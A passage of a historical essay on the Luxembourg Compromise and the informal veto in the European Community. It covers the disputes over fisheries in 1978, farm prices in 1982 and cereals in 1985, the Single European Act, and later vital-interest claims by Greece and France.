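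States that joined later generally sided with France. The British government understood the veto to be part of Community life when it entered in 1973. At the end of the decade, three senior figures known as the "wise men" consulted all nine governments and found none in favour of a majority vote when another state's very important interests were at stake. Robert Marjolin, the former French commissioner and one of the three, reported this in his memoirs. His account suggests that the five now accepted in practice the veto they had refused to accept in writing. But in 1983 they supported abolishing it, while France and the four newer members, Britain, Ireland, Denmark and Greece, wanted to keep it.

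### A blockade or a political foundation

Most textbooks say that France obtained a veto in January 1966 in exchange for its return, and that European lawmaking then stagnated until governments began voting again in the 1980s. The Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory calls the declaration the "lock-in point of a veto culture". De Gaulle told his government on 2 February, "Supranationalism has disappeared." Some of his admirers give much the same account as the textbooks and approve of the result.

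Van Middelaar thinks this account misses how the agreement kept every state in the Community without changing the treaty. The treaty required a move to majority voting on 1 January 1966, but France refused. The other five could not force France to accept being outvoted, and France could not force them to rewrite the treaty, so the six got past the deadline by leaving the conflict open. He compares the Community to someone standing with one foot on each bank of a river, able to put weight on either the veto or the majority rule.

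Van Middelaar also believes that the agreement turned a legal and administrative organisation into a political one. The Commission had tended to treat disputes as technical problems with correct answers, and spoke to governments about their obligations. In Luxembourg the ministers acknowledged that national interests could conflict and that governments needed time to bargain over them. They also accepted, at least tacitly, that European decisions depended on national governments for their authority. He considers an agreement to disagree the minimum that any political community needs, and compares it to the Edict of Nantes of 1598, which let French Catholics and Protestants live in one kingdom without settling their religious quarrel.

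The agreement brought France back and made another boycott less likely, because a government could now block a decision without staying away from meetings. But a concession short of a veto might also have worked. The presidential election had weakened de Gaulle, and France could no longer count on its absence to stop farm laws. If the five had insisted on Spaak's three readings, France would have gained a long delay but no veto. De Gaulle might have accepted that or continued the boycott.

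The two accounts are more compatible than van Middelaar suggests. He calls the veto culture after 1966 "intemperate", and an arrangement can keep every state in the negotiations while making it hard for them to decide anything. His image of the river crossing is the weaker part of his argument, because it relies on knowing that governments later accepted majority voting. He explains that change partly by events that had little to do with the 1966 text, such as the first direct elections to the European Parliament in 1979 and François Mitterrand's election as French president in 1981.

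### Weiler's argument about binding law

The veto may also have helped governments accept stronger European law. In *The Transformation of Europe* (1991), the legal scholar J.H.H. Weiler writes that in the Community's early decades, lawyers saw it becoming more like a federal state, while political scientists saw it becoming less like one. He argues that the two developments were connected.

The legal development came from the Court of Justice, which in 1963 introduced *direct effect*, the doctrine that people and companies can rely on clear Community rules in their national courts. From 1964 it added *supremacy*, under which a Community rule prevails over a conflicting national law, even one passed later. Under ordinary international law, a government that ignored a treaty rule at home would usually face complaints only from other governments, but now its own citizens could take it to court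 there.

Weiler explains the connection with two terms from the economist Albert Hirschman. *Exit* means leaving an organisation, and *voice* means trying to change it from within. When exit becomes harder, members demand more voice. The main temptation for Community governments was what Weiler calls *selective exit*, or staying in while avoiding inconvenient obligations. The Court's doctrines made this much harder. Because governments could not escape a law once the Council had adopted it, they had more reason to want control over its adoption, and the veto gave them that control. Governments could tolerate strong courts more easily if they had accepted every new law the courts might enforce against them.

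Being outvoted in the Community had more serious consequences for a state than being outvoted in an ordinary international organisation. Couve gave the example of a grain price that a majority imposed on Germany. The five other governments might have hesitated to confront Germany if it refused to apply the price, but a German grain trader could have gone to a German court, which would have had to apply the Community rule.

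This does not explain why France demanded a veto in the first place. De Gaulle had rejected rule by a foreign majority in May 1962, before either doctrine existed. The Court does not come up in Pescatore's record of the January talks or in France's ten complaints about the Commission.

Weiler's argument better explains why governments put up with the Court afterwards. Around 1971 the Court widened the Community's power to make treaties with other countries. It also ruled that member states could no longer legislate on their own in some fields, such as trade policy. Governments went along with this while they still had the veto, but they may have had other reasons. For example, they could overturn the Court's reading of the treaty only by amending it, which required unanimity.

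National judges also had to accept the new doctrines, and a veto in the Council did not address their main concern. Weiler himself writes that courts in countries such as Germany and Italy could hardly have accepted supremacy without some protection for fundamental rights. France's highest administrative court resisted supremacy until 1989, two years after the Single European Act had widened majority voting. Judges do not speak for their governments, but France does not fit well with the argument that the veto made supremacy acceptable. Weiler also points to the governments' declining political will and to de Gaulle's influence, as the Dutch law professor Schermers notes in a comment on the article.

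The veto also protected governments only against new laws. The Court could still apply the treaty and existing regulations, sometimes more broadly than governments had expected, and a minister could not stop this by objecting in the Council. Where the Court had barred states from legislating on their own, a single objection could prevent any new law from being passed, because the Council would not vote. A state that needed a new rule in such a field had to offer the objector something in return for its agreement.

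## Three vital-interest claims: fisheries in 1978, farm prices in 1982, cereals in 1985

Governments rarely declared a vital interest openly, so the few well-documented claims are the best evidence of what happened when a government relied on the informal veto. When Britain objected to fisheries agreements in 1978, the president held no vote. When it objected to farm prices in 1982, the president called a vote and Britain lost. Germany objected to a cut in cereal prices in 1985, and the president again called a vote, but five other governments refused to take part and the cut failed.

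### Fisheries agreements, July 1978

At a summit in Paris in December 1974, the heads of government had already agreed to stop making every decision depend on the consent of all, whatever each of them thought of the 1966 text. Xavier Deniau, a French member of parliament, writes in *Voting in the Council of Ministers of the European Communities* (1984) that until recently ministers had never acted on this promise. He thought that the newer member states had strengthened the preference for consensus.

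Britain was one of those countries. In 1978 the nine member governments were negotiating a common fisheries policy, which would set how they shared the fish in their waters. John Silkin, the British minister responsible, told the other governments in June how strongly and unanimously the House of Commons felt about the industry, according to Hansard (1978).

Germany held the Presidency when the fisheries ministers met again on 24 and 25 July. Silkin said in a written answer the next day (Hansard, 1978) that the Germans had tried to make Britain accept majority voting on fisheries. He refused because he thought it would damage Britain's position in the wider negotiation. He then opposed framework agreements on fishing with the Faroes, Sweden and Norway.

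Later official accounts mention only Sweden and the Faroes. Lynda Chalker of the Foreign Office told Parliament that Britain had asked the Council to defer a vote on those two agreements because they affected its "fundamental national interests", and that no vote took place (Hansard (1986)). According to a government answer in Hansard (1999), this was why the German Presidency did not push for a vote. Silkin may have opposed the Norwegian agreement without making a formal claim about it.

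Britain had ten of the Council's 58 votes, too few to block the agreements alone. The president did not call a vote, so it is not known how many governments would have supported Silkin. The others also lost little by giving way, because boats could keep working while the longer-term agreements were on hold. At the same meeting, the governments shared out the Community's catch off northern Norway and the Faroes and agreed in principle to extend the temporary arrangements for fishing in one another's waters.

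### Farm prices and the British budget dispute

In 1982, Britain claimed a vital interest in farm prices to seek a better deal on its contribution to the Community budget. Agriculture took about two-thirds of Community spending, and Britain paid in much more than it received. In May 1980, its partners had agreed to refund £1.5 billion over two years and to look for a lasting solution. *The European Community* (1982), a Conservative Research Department briefing available from the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, summarises the dispute from the governing party's side.

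Agriculture ministers set farm prices every year, and they met eight times between January and May 1982 to agree on those for 1982–83. The British minister, Peter Walker, wanted changes to particular items, such as a smaller rise in the milk price. He also maintained a *general reserve*, withholding consent to the whole package until the ten governments settled the budget. He argued that they had all agreed in London in November 1981 to deal with prices and the budget in parallel.

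By 11 May every other government had withdrawn its objections, as Walker reported in Hansard (1982). Only Britain was still delaying a price rise for farmers in all ten countries.

Walker knew that the others might not accept this. The Christian Science Monitor's *EC's new policy on food prices sets British teeth on edge* reported on 20 May that the vote had surprised Britain, but declassified British files make that hard to believe. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *European policy (Common Agricultural Policy (CAP)) (Part 10)* (2013) lists a letter of 10 May about a telegram from Walker to the foreign secretary, Francis Pym. Walker wanted Pym to act before the next morning to discourage Britain's partners, "in particular the French and the Commission", from getting round the Luxembourg Compromise. The ministers did not vote on 11 May, but about a week later they got round the compromise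 as Walker had feared.

The foreign ministers discussed the budget on 17 May, and Britain rejected their offer. That evening eight of the ten governments agreed to extend sanctions against Argentina, whose forces had invaded the Falkland Islands in April. Walker later said that no minister had ever connected the Falklands with farm prices. Lord Soames, a former agriculture minister and European commissioner, accepted that there was no formal link but doubted that Britain's partners could keep the subjects apart in their minds. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1982), he imagined the German foreign minister going home to explain that he had supported Britain over Argentina, and that Britain had blocked his farmers' prices and now wanted Germany to pay more into the budget.

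### Forty-five votes on 18 May

The Belgian president of the Agriculture Council announced the next day that he would put the prices to a vote. Walker replied that important national interests were involved and that the ministers had to continue discussions until they agreed unanimously. Denmark and Greece joined his protest. The president went ahead anyway, and the other ministers voted on each of the 62 clauses while the British, Danish and Greek ministers refused to take part. A British diplomatic telegram, summarised in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Agriculture Council* (1982), reported "scenes of bitter recrimination".

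The Council now had 63 votes, and a Commission proposal needed 45 of them. Deniau gives the weights. Britain, France, Germany and Italy had ten each, Belgium, Greece and the Netherlands five each, Denmark and Ireland three each, and Luxembourg two. The seven governments that voted for the package therefore had exactly the number they needed:

10 (France) + 10 (Germany) + 10 (Italy) + 5 (Belgium) + 5 (the Netherlands) + 3 (Ireland) + 2 (Luxembourg) = 45.

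Britain, Greece and Denmark had the remaining 18 votes, one short of a blocking minority. If any of the other seven had refused to vote on 18 May, the package would have failed. Even Luxembourg's two votes were needed, although in the Community of six its single vote could never have changed the result on a Commission proposal.

France and Ireland had the most awkward choice, since both supported the veto in principle. France had invented it, and Ireland had joined the Community in 1973, with Britain and Denmark, when it was well established. Walker complained that three of the four newer members, all but Ireland, had protested at the vote. Without Ireland's three votes, the majority would have had only 42. The five governments that disliked the veto could not have defeated Britain by themselves, so the outcome depended on France and Ireland rejecting Britain's use of it.

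According to Deniau, Britain had counted on some governments being unable to reject a vital-interest claim without reopening the argument at home over supranational power. It was reasonable to expect this of France. But French farmers were waiting for higher prices, and Britain wanted its partners to pay more of the budget.

### Whether the interest concerned the decision

Chalker later explained that Britain had too few supporters in 1982 because other governments thought a state could invoke the compromise only for an interest "directly related to the subject under discussion". On this view, Britain could have claimed a vital interest in the price of milk or cereals, but it could not block a decision on those prices to get its way on another issue.

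The 1966 text partly supports the majority. Its first clause concerns decisions in which very important interests are "at stake", which suggests that the decision itself must affect the interest. But the text has no rule on who judges whether such an interest is at stake, so in 1982 the governments that wanted to pass the farm prices also decided that Britain's objection did not count.

Walker did not accept that the subjects were separate, and told the Commons on 19 May that there was "a direct and organic link" between farm prices and the budget (Hansard (1982)). The Commission expected the new prices to cost the Community more than £900 million in a full year. Walker put Britain's share at about £120 million, so the decision would worsen its budget problem.

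Soames questioned this figure. It measured the cost of the new prices against no increase, but Britain had never asked for a freeze. The relevant figure was the difference in cost between the package and the prices Britain would have accepted, which was presumably much smaller. He thought a veto would have been proper if Britain had wanted no increase while the others wanted 10%. It was much harder to justify if Britain was willing to pay for most of the increase and wanted to delay the rest until it got its refund.

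The government's own statements support Soames. Walker said he agreed with substantial parts of the package and would have continued negotiating over lamb, milk, some cereals and Mediterranean products. The Conservative briefing went further, describing the main substance of the price agreement as "not objectionable" to Britain. Deniau likewise concluded that Britain was not disputing the new prices but wanted to delay them to secure a larger refund.

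Walker's stronger argument was that the governments had promised to settle the two subjects in parallel. If all ten had agreed to that in November, the majority broke its word by taking the prices first. But a broken promise about the order of business is a different complaint from a threat to a vital interest. France itself had objected to similar tactics in June 1965, when three of its partners tied farm finance to a larger package.

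The majority also used other arguments. According to Deniau, the French minister for external relations said that the compromise "must not apply to implementing measures", meaning decisions that carry out an existing policy. This would have excluded the annual farm prices, however directly they affected the objecting country. It was an odd position for France, since de Gaulle had demanded protection from majority voting largely with agriculture in mind. France and Italy also recorded in the minutes that the compromise had never been meant to let one state "paralyse the normal functioning of the Community".

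Without the requirement of a direct link, a government could block any decision, even one it agreed with, until the others gave it what it wanted elsewhere. But governments can disagree about where one subject ends and another begins. Soames described how ministers usually traded concessions within the price negotiations. Germany might want more for cereals and Italy more for Mediterranean crops, and neither agreed until it was satisfied, so prices rose for all products. The majority did not object to that kind of bargaining. In 1978, too, Silkin resisted majority voting partly to protect his position on the wider fisheries policy, but the agreements he opposed were also about fishing, so the link was easier to defend.

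Walker doubted that any document could define a national interest in advance. He told the Commons that the Community had until then accepted each government's own view of its interests. After 18 May a government could no longer rely on this, since it also had to persuade enough of the others that its claim concerned the matter being decided.

### The budget settlement and the Stuttgart declarations

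The farm prices became Community law on 20 May. Walker acknowledged that the Council had adopted them legally and said Britain would apply them, because refusing would be unlawful. Some members of Parliament wanted to withhold Britain's budget payments, and the Christian Science Monitor reported talk in the government of a boycott. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, said Britain would remain a full member and try to reverse the decision about the compromise.

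Walker's position was not entirely consistent. When asked, he gave an assurance that Britain would never accept or implement a fisheries policy that the other member states had passed by majority. John Morris, a Labour member, asked how he could promise this while applying farm prices adopted in the same way. Walker answered only that it would be illegal not to implement the prices.

British diplomats had warned that the Community needed a budget decision the following week to avoid "a really acute crisis", according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Council of Ministers (Agriculture) 17/18 May* (1982). On 25 May the foreign ministers agreed to give Britain £480 million for 1982, which reduced its net contribution from about £855 million to £375 million. Britain therefore got its refund despite losing the vote. The pressure may even have helped, since the other members now had an angry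 partner to placate. But Soames thought Britain could have had an equally good settlement, perhaps a better one, on 17 May, before the vote on prices.

The constitutional question took longer. Roy Jenkins, who had recently been president of the Commission, told the Commons that the compromise had to apply "either to everybody or to nobody". Walker agreed and concluded that it must apply to everybody. The British government now wanted a written guarantee. Germany and Italy had proposed a "European Act" to strengthen cooperation among the ten member states. According to the Conservative briefing, their draft combined more majority voting with a veto over whatever a state considered vital. Walker found it remarkable that these two governments had just helped to override Britain.

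The negotiations over the proposal ended with the European Council's *Solemn Declaration on European Union* (1983), which the heads of government signed in Stuttgart on 19 June. The declaration did not include the guarantee that Britain wanted. Its section on the Council described applying the treaties' voting procedures as "of vital importance" and encouraged states to consider abstaining where unanimity was necessary. The declaration did not amend any treaty, as Thatcher told Parliament (Hansard (1983)).

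Governments could still attach their own statements to the minutes. Britain and four others recorded that if a state considered that its very important interests were involved, discussion should continue until everyone agreed. Malcolm Rifkind, the Foreign Office minister, described their position in Hansard (1983) without naming the other four. The four were evidently France, Ireland, Denmark and Greece, the other governments that wanted to keep the veto that year.

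The statements gave the five states good reason to expect one another's support. Together they had 31 votes, and 19 were enough to block a proposal. Even Denmark or Ireland, with three votes each, could be confident of blocking one if the other four kept to their statements.

But this left the dispute of 1982 unresolved. In Rifkind's summary, it was enough that a state "considers" its very important interests to be involved, so the state making the claim appears to decide whether it is valid. Britain had met that condition on 18 May, yet France and Ireland had voted against Britain. Either they had changed their minds, or they still expected a claim to concern the decision at hand. Rifkind called the 1982 vote an exception and expected the older practice to continue.

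### Cereal prices, June 1985

Germany tested that expectation two years later, although it had wanted to abolish the veto. To contain the cost of farm support, the Commission proposed cutting the common prices for cereals and rapeseed by 1.8%. In May the ministers settled most of the year's other farm prices but not these. A British member of Parliament complained in Hansard (1985) that Germany had refused to accept a cut of more than 0.9%, after the others had softened other parts of the package to win its agreement.

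The ministers returned to cereals in Luxembourg on 11 and 12 June. When the Italian president, Filippo Pandolfi, announced that he would call a vote on ten draft regulations, the German minister, Ignaz Kiechle, formally invoked the 1966 text's second clause, which set out France's view. He said that a very important German interest was involved and that negotiations had to continue until everyone agreed.

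Michael Jopling, Walker's successor, described what followed in a statement printed in Hansard (1985). He objected to the vote on principle and said he would neither vote nor abstain. The Danish, French, Greek and Irish ministers made similar statements. Pandolfi still put the regulations to a vote, and Britain, these four countries and Germany refused to take part.

| State | Votes | Farm prices, May 1982 | Cereal prices, June 1985 |
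|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 10 | Claimed a vital interest | Refused to vote |
| France | 10 | Voted in favour | Refused to vote |
| Germany | 10 | Voted in favour | Claimed a vital interest |
| Italy | 10 | Voted in favour | Took part |
| Belgium | 5 | Voted in favour | Took part |
| Greece | 5 | Refused to vote | Refused to vote |
| Netherlands | 5 | Voted in favour | Took part |
| Denmark | 3 | Refused to vote | Refused to vote |
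| Ireland | 3 | Voted in favour | Refused to vote |
| Luxembourg | 2 | Voted in favour | Took part |
| Votes available to the majority | | 45 | 22 |

Germany and its supporters had 41 votes, which left the other four governments with less than half of what they needed. This was more support than Germany required. With only Denmark and Greece behind it, Germany would have had 18 votes and lost, exactly as Britain had, but the support of any one other government would have been enough.

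Jopling helped Germany defeat a price cut he wanted because he cared more about preserving the rule that had not protected Britain in 1982. He regretted that the Council had failed to agree on "sensible price arrangements" and called the result a serious setback for reform of the farm policy.

*The moment of truth* (Der Spiegel, 1985) gives a more cynical account. According to the magazine, the British wanted a vote to show the Germans how much they needed the veto, while the veto's opponents wanted to force a majority decision on Bonn for once. This conflicts with Jopling's formal objection to the vote, though he could have objected and still been pleased with the result. Der Spiegel also reports that Pandolfi told Kiechle, "There are moments when one has to face up to the truth."

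The timing embarrassed Helmut Kohl, the German chancellor, who hoped to use a summit in Milan at the end of the month to reduce the use of vetoes. He argued that Germany's claim had helped his case by showing how easily domestic pressure led governments to obstruct the Community. Der Spiegel found this argument specious and the price cut "risible".

### What the Commission did next

Germany had stopped the Council from adopting the cut, but the Council still had to set prices before the new marketing years began, on 1 July for rapeseed and durum wheat and on 1 August for other cereals. Straight after the vote, Jopling had pointed out that without a Council decision, the Commission would have to decide how to manage the markets.

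The Commission decided on 19 June to take "precautionary measures" until the Council reached a final decision. According to Jopling's answer in Hansard (1985), these would broadly reduce the previous year's cereal and rapeseed prices by 1.8%, the same cut Germany had just blocked.

Kiechle still opposed the reduction when the ministers met again on 15 and 16 July, and no other government had changed its position. The Commission announced it would continue the measures for rapeseed and durum wheat and apply similar ones to other cereals from August. It would also let governments make an extra payment at the end of the season for breadmaking wheat and rye, and shorten farmers' wait for payment when public agencies bought their grain. Jopling's report in Hansard (1985) shows that both softer terms had already been in the June proposals. Kiechle had therefore won no visible improvement for German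 farmers by holding out, although he could tell them he had never agreed to the cut.

The German government blamed Jacques Delors, the Commission president, for forcing the June vote and accused him of wanting to make Germany look small. Britain had supported Germany's right to block the decision but did not help it against the Commission. When a member of Parliament asked Rifkind to protest, Rifkind said a protest was "not called for" because the measures did not prejudge the Council's final decision (Hansard's *Cereal Prices (German Veto)*).

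How useful a veto was therefore depended partly on what happened if the ministers decided nothing. In 1978 the temporary fishing arrangements continued, which suited Britain. In 1985 the Commission itself introduced the policy Germany opposed. Germany could stop the Council from outvoting it, but it could not make the Council replace the Commission's measures with higher prices, because the other governments could refuse.

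### Why the outcomes differed

| | Fisheries, 1978 | Farm prices, 1982 | Cereals, 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the decision | Direct, though Britain also had the wider fisheries policy in mind | Mainly through the budget | Direct |
| Supporters | Unknown, since nobody voted | Denmark and Greece | Britain, Denmark, France, Greece and Ireland |
| President's choice | Germany held no vote | Belgium called a vote | Italy called a vote |
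| Claimant's weight | 10 of 58 votes | 10 of 63 | 10 of 63 |
| Result in the Council | Agreements deferred | Prices adopted | Price cut not adopted |

More governments were willing to support Germany's successful claim in 1985 than Britain's failed claim in 1982, because France and Ireland left the majority. The claimant's weight and the president's choice do not explain the different results, since Britain and Germany had ten votes each and both presidents called a vote. With Britain now supporting the claimant, either France or Ireland could have stayed with the majority in 1985 without changing the result.

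The requirement of a direct link fits what France and Ireland did. They rejected Britain's attempt to block farm prices over the budget, but accepted Germany's objection to the cereal price itself. The French argument about implementing measures does not fit, because in 1985 France supported Germany over the kind of annual price decision that France had wanted to exclude from the veto in 1982.

Governments scrutinized the size of the interest less closely. Britain had hundreds of millions of pounds at stake in the budget dispute, while Germany was resisting a 1.8% cut in cereal prices and might have accepted half of that. On size alone, Britain had at least as good a case. The other governments apparently treated a direct link as enough and let Germany judge how important the prices were to it.

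Other explanations are also plausible. In 1982 a government that respected Britain's claim would have had to deny its own farmers a price rise. In 1985 supporting Germany meant sparing farmers a price cut, which was politically much easier. The Stuttgart statements had also been on record for two years, and Britain had an obvious interest in restoring the veto after its defeat. Any of these could have produced the same votes, even if nobody cared about the link between the claim and the decision.

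These cases also provide little evidence of how often the veto worked. The British government admitted in Hansard (1999) that neither it nor the Council's secretariat kept formal records of claims, so there is no full list to compare them with. Open confrontations leave more evidence than the many occasions when a president quietly postponed a decision. All three claimants were large states, so the cases cannot show whether Luxembourg or Denmark would have received the same support. Most of the evidence about what ministers said comes from the British side, and British ministers had reason to present the compromise as a settled convention that others had broken.

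Some British politicians wanted to make claims harder to abuse. Soames had suggested in 1982 that a government should announce at the start of a debate that it wanted unanimity, then defend its reasons to the others. Geoffrey Howe, Pym's successor as foreign secretary, put a similar plan to his Community colleagues in 1985. Under this plan, described in Hansard (1985), a state that wanted discussion to continue until everyone agreed would have to explain "fully and formally" to the foreign ministers why its very important interests were at stake. A government in Britain's position in 1982 would have found that uncomfortable, because the foreign ministers were also negotiating the budget and would have known what it really wanted. But Howe's plan did not give the foreign ministers the power to reject an explanation they found unconvincing.

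## The Single European Act and the return of voting

The European Council, the regular summit of the ten member states' heads of government, met in Milan on 28 and 29 June 1985, about two weeks after Germany had blocked the cut in cereal prices. The leaders argued over how the Community should take decisions.

### The majority vote in Milan

A committee that the heads of government had set up at Fontainebleau the year before wanted to improve how the Council of Ministers took decisions. Its Danish, Greek and British members dissented, according to a summary by IAI, an Italian institute for international affairs. They wanted to keep the veto for when a state thought its vital interests were at stake.

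Britain did not object to majority voting in principle. Rifkind told Parliament just before the summit that more than 40 articles of the Treaty of Rome already provided for it, but that the Council usually put off votes to seek unanimity (Hansard (1985)). The British government wanted ministers to use those articles more regularly, as long as a state could still insist on further discussion when a very important interest was at stake. This did not require a new treaty.

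Bettino Craxi, the Italian prime minister, chaired the summit and wanted a conference to amend the treaty. Article 236 let a simple majority call one, so six of the ten governments were enough. Craxi surprised the others by putting the question to a vote. The conclusions of the European Council (1985) list Belgium, Germany, France, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands in favour. NZPA-Reuter's *E.E.C. divided over path to efficiency* reported that Britain, Denmark and Greece opposed the plan because they feared for their veto rights. Consensus had been the rule at these summits. According to *1985*, from Bocconi University's policy institute IEP@BU, this was the first time a presidency had proposed a majority vote.

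France and Ireland had supported Germany's veto earlier that month, but they now helped to outvote three other defenders of the veto. The vote was only to hold a conference, and any new treaty would formally require every government's consent. Thatcher predicted that the conference would fail for that reason. The same requirement meant that the three outvoted governments could attend without much risk, but they could no longer keep treaty reform off the agenda.

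### What the Act changed

The conference opened in Luxembourg on 9 September, and the heads of government settled the main points there on 2 and 3 December. *The Single European Act* (1986) put their agreement into treaty form and took effect on 1 July 1987. Spain and Portugal, which joined the Community in January 1986, signed it too.

The Act committed the members to complete the single market by the end of 1992. This meant replacing or aligning hundreds of national rules that hindered trade. Under Article 100 of the Treaty of Rome, the Council could align such rules only by unanimity. Baroness Young of the Foreign Office told the House of Lords that the Community had taken 17 years to agree on a law letting architects work in any member state, and still had none for engineers (Hansard (1986)). The new Article 100a allowed the Council to adopt most single-market laws by qualified majority.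 The table follows the list Howe gave Parliament (Hansard (1985)).

| Subject | Voting rule under the Act |
|---|---|
| Most laws aligning national rules for the single market | Qualified majority |
| Changes to the common external tariff | Qualified majority |
| Parts of the rules on professions, services, capital, and sea and air transport | Mostly qualified majority |
| Specific technology programmes | Qualified majority |
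| Environment | Unanimity, unless all governments agreed to vote by majority |
| Taxation, free movement of persons, employees' rights | Unanimity |

The Act removed many formal vetoes but did not mention the informal one, so neither critics nor defenders of that veto obtained a written rule. Britain had suggested in Milan that a state should put in writing the interest it was invoking. Thatcher told the Commons in December that the other delegations had not pursued the matter (*European Council (Luxembourg)*).

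The governments had spent months negotiating an extension of majority voting, although they had rarely used the majority voting they already had. If ministers continued to defer to every objection, Article 100a would make little difference.

The Act also made it harder to postpone decisions on many single-market laws indefinitely. The European Parliament could now propose amendments after the Council had reached a provisional position, and the Council then had three months to act on the revised text before it lapsed. A lapse suited governments that wanted to block the law, but its supporters now had to hold a vote before the deadline to prevent one.

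### A way for outvoted states to keep their own rules

Article 100a(4) gave some protection to a state that lost a vote. After the Council had adopted a single-market law by qualified majority, a government could notify the Commission that it considered national provisions necessary, justifying them on grounds such as public security, the health of people, animals or plants, or the protection of the environment or the workplace. The Commission then checked that the provisions were not arbitrary discrimination or a disguised barrier to trade. The Commission or another member state could take a suspected abuse directly to the Court of Justice.

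Suppose the Council allowed paint to contain up to 10 grams of a toxic solvent per litre, while Danish law allowed only 5. With an informal veto, Denmark could protect its limit only by blocking the law for all twelve countries. Under Article 100a(4), the common rule could apply in the other eleven, and Denmark could ask to keep its stricter limit.

The clause also settled who judges a state's claim, which the ministers had left open in 1966. The state decided whether it needed an exception, but the Commission had to confirm the exception and the Court could review it. Governments that would never have let a court define their vital interests accepted these checks when the list of permitted grounds was narrower.

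British ministers presented the clause as one of their main safeguards. Thatcher cited rabies controls as an example, and Young said that Britain could "retain or introduce" national measures to protect health. But a government could not use the clause to shield its insurers or airlines from foreign competition, because economic harm was not an accepted ground.

### Who decides when to vote

The Council amended its own rules of procedure on 20 July 1987, less than three weeks after the Act took effect (Council of the European Communities, *Amendment of the Council's Rules of procedure*, 1987). Until then, only the president could decide to open a vote. Afterwards he also had to open one if a minister or the Commission asked and a majority of the Council's members agreed. In a later edition of the rules, reproduced by CVCE, the president is "required to open a voting procedure" in this case.

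A majority of members meant seven of the twelve, whatever their voting weights. With Spain and Portugal, the Council had 76 votes, of which a Commission proposal needed 54, so 23 votes could block it. The six states with the most votes had 53 between them:

Britain, France, Germany and Italy had 10 votes each, and Spain had 8. Together with one of the states that had 5 votes (Belgium, Greece, the Netherlands or Portugal), they had 53.

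Any group with 54 votes therefore included at least seven states, so any group that could pass a proposal could also demand a vote on it.

The change mattered because the informal veto had depended heavily on the chair, as in the fisheries dispute of 1978. Under the new rule, a sympathetic chair could delay a vote only as long as the majority allowed it.

But under the new rule, governments could still help another government block a decision by refusing to vote, as five had done for Germany in 1985. They could also decline to demand a vote, even on a measure they supported. The objector now had to persuade several ministers, instead of the Council president, to prevent a vote.

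### Whether the Compromise survived

British ministers insisted that the Luxembourg Compromise remained in force. Thatcher called it "unaffected" by the Single European Act, and Young said that its operation had "in no way been changed". They had a good case on the wording of the 1966 text. It applied to decisions that the Council could take by majority, and the Act created more of those, so the Compromise arguably now covered more subjects.

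Lord Bruce of Donington, a Labour peer, was not reassured. He told the Lords that the defeat over farm prices in 1982 had shown that the veto worked only when other states agreed with Britain's reasons. He also read out a letter in which Young admitted that "we did not rely on the Luxembourg Compromise to secure our interests" in negotiating the Act. The government had insisted on unanimity for taxation and written exceptions for health, which suggests that it did not entirely trust the informal veto either.

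Baroness Llewelyn-Davies, who chaired the Lords committee on the European Communities, thought the veto "may not be dead" but was "moribund". She explained that even officials in the Council's committees could hold up a proposal by warning that their minister would veto it later. She expected the Act to create political momentum that would make such threats much less believable. Her committee doubted that Britain could invoke the veto if the Commission, most of the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments were united against it.

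The two sides were partly discussing different things. Ministers were defending a state's freedom to claim a vital interest, which nobody had taken away, while the critics doubted that the claim would work. The British government still held its position in 1994, when the Foreign Office minister David Heathcoat-Amory told Parliament that Britain could invoke the Compromise if it was about to be outvoted on a very important interest (Hansard (1994)).

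### Greece and the green drachma, 1988

The first known test came in the annual farm-price negotiations of June 1988. After four days of talks in Luxembourg, eleven agriculture ministers were ready to accept a compromise package. The Greek minister then invoked the Luxembourg Compromise and the negotiations broke down, according to the British minister, John MacGregor, in Hansard.

The dispute apparently concerned the "green drachma", the special exchange rate at which the Community converted its common farm prices into drachmas. This rate had drifted from the market rate, and the Community corrected for the gap with payments and charges at the border. Because Greece had a weak currency, these worked as a tax on its farm exports and a subsidy on imports, and it wanted to reduce them.

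Greece had five votes and the other member states had 71, when they needed only 54. They could also have forced a vote under the new rules of procedure, but they kept negotiating. They agreed that nothing else in the package would change, and a week later the ministers settled the Greek point and endorsed the package, as MacGregor reported in Hansard (1988).

By 7 July Greece had withdrawn its agreement to the settlement, saying that it had misunderstood the terms for the green drachma and that a vital national interest was at stake. MacGregor said in Hansard (1988) that the governments had not yet resolved the problem.

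This is good evidence that the informal veto still existed a year after the Act. A small state with no known supporters made eleven others wait, which Britain had failed to do in 1982. Its claim was directly related to the decision, and the others could satisfy it without reopening the whole package. But the case concerned agriculture, where the Council could already vote by majority before the Act, so it does not show that ministers would have been as patient over a single-market law.

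The Greek case also shows how hard it is to count vital-interest claims. When a member of Parliament asked in January 1989 for every use of the Compromise since July 1987, Chalker listed only the Greek claim of 17 June 1988 (Hansard (1989)). She did not mention that Greece had cited a vital interest again a few weeks later. Since neither the British government nor the Council's secretariat kept formal records, a fall in known claims could mean that governments made fewer claims or that they objected less formally.

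### France and the Blair House agreement, 1992–93

France came close to formally claiming a vital interest in the Uruguay Round, the world trade negotiations that ran from 1986 to 1993. The Commission negotiated for all twelve member states, and the Council could approve the result by qualified majority. In November 1992 the Commission reached a farm deal with the United States at Blair House in Washington. The deal required the Community to cut the volume of its subsidised farm exports by 21% over six years. A separate agreement restricted the land on which European farmers could grow oilseeds.

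France was Europe's largest farm exporter and faced elections in March 1993. Its government said the Commission had exceeded its instructions, and from February it threatened to invoke the Luxembourg Compromise. The political scientist Sophie Meunier writes in *Divided but United* that observers doubted whether the other states would accept that a vital French interest was at stake. American negotiators took the threat seriously and followed a European legal debate about whether the Compromise had survived the Single European Act.

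The threat did not stop the oilseeds agreement. A new French government accepted it in May, and the foreign ministers endorsed it on 8 June. The Los Angeles Times' *The Great Trade War* (1993) reported that France had backed down under heavy pressure from all eleven partners. In return, the agriculture ministers increased payments to farmers for leaving land unplanted.

France was more successful with the main farm deal. Helmut Kohl, the German chancellor, surprised his own government in late August by calling the deal unacceptable as it stood. Belgium held the Presidency and feared that an isolated France would use its veto, so it arranged a special Council of foreign, trade and agriculture ministers for 20 September. The ministers asked the Commission to seek "clarification" from the United States and report back regularly. They also decided to approve the final trade agreement by consensus.

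In December the United States agreed to extend a truce on legal challenges to farm subsidies from six years to nine, move most of the export cuts to later years, and use a new base period. The new base period alone allowed the Community to export eight million more tonnes of subsidised grain. Meunier concludes that France had "reinstated" the veto and used it to shape the final deal.

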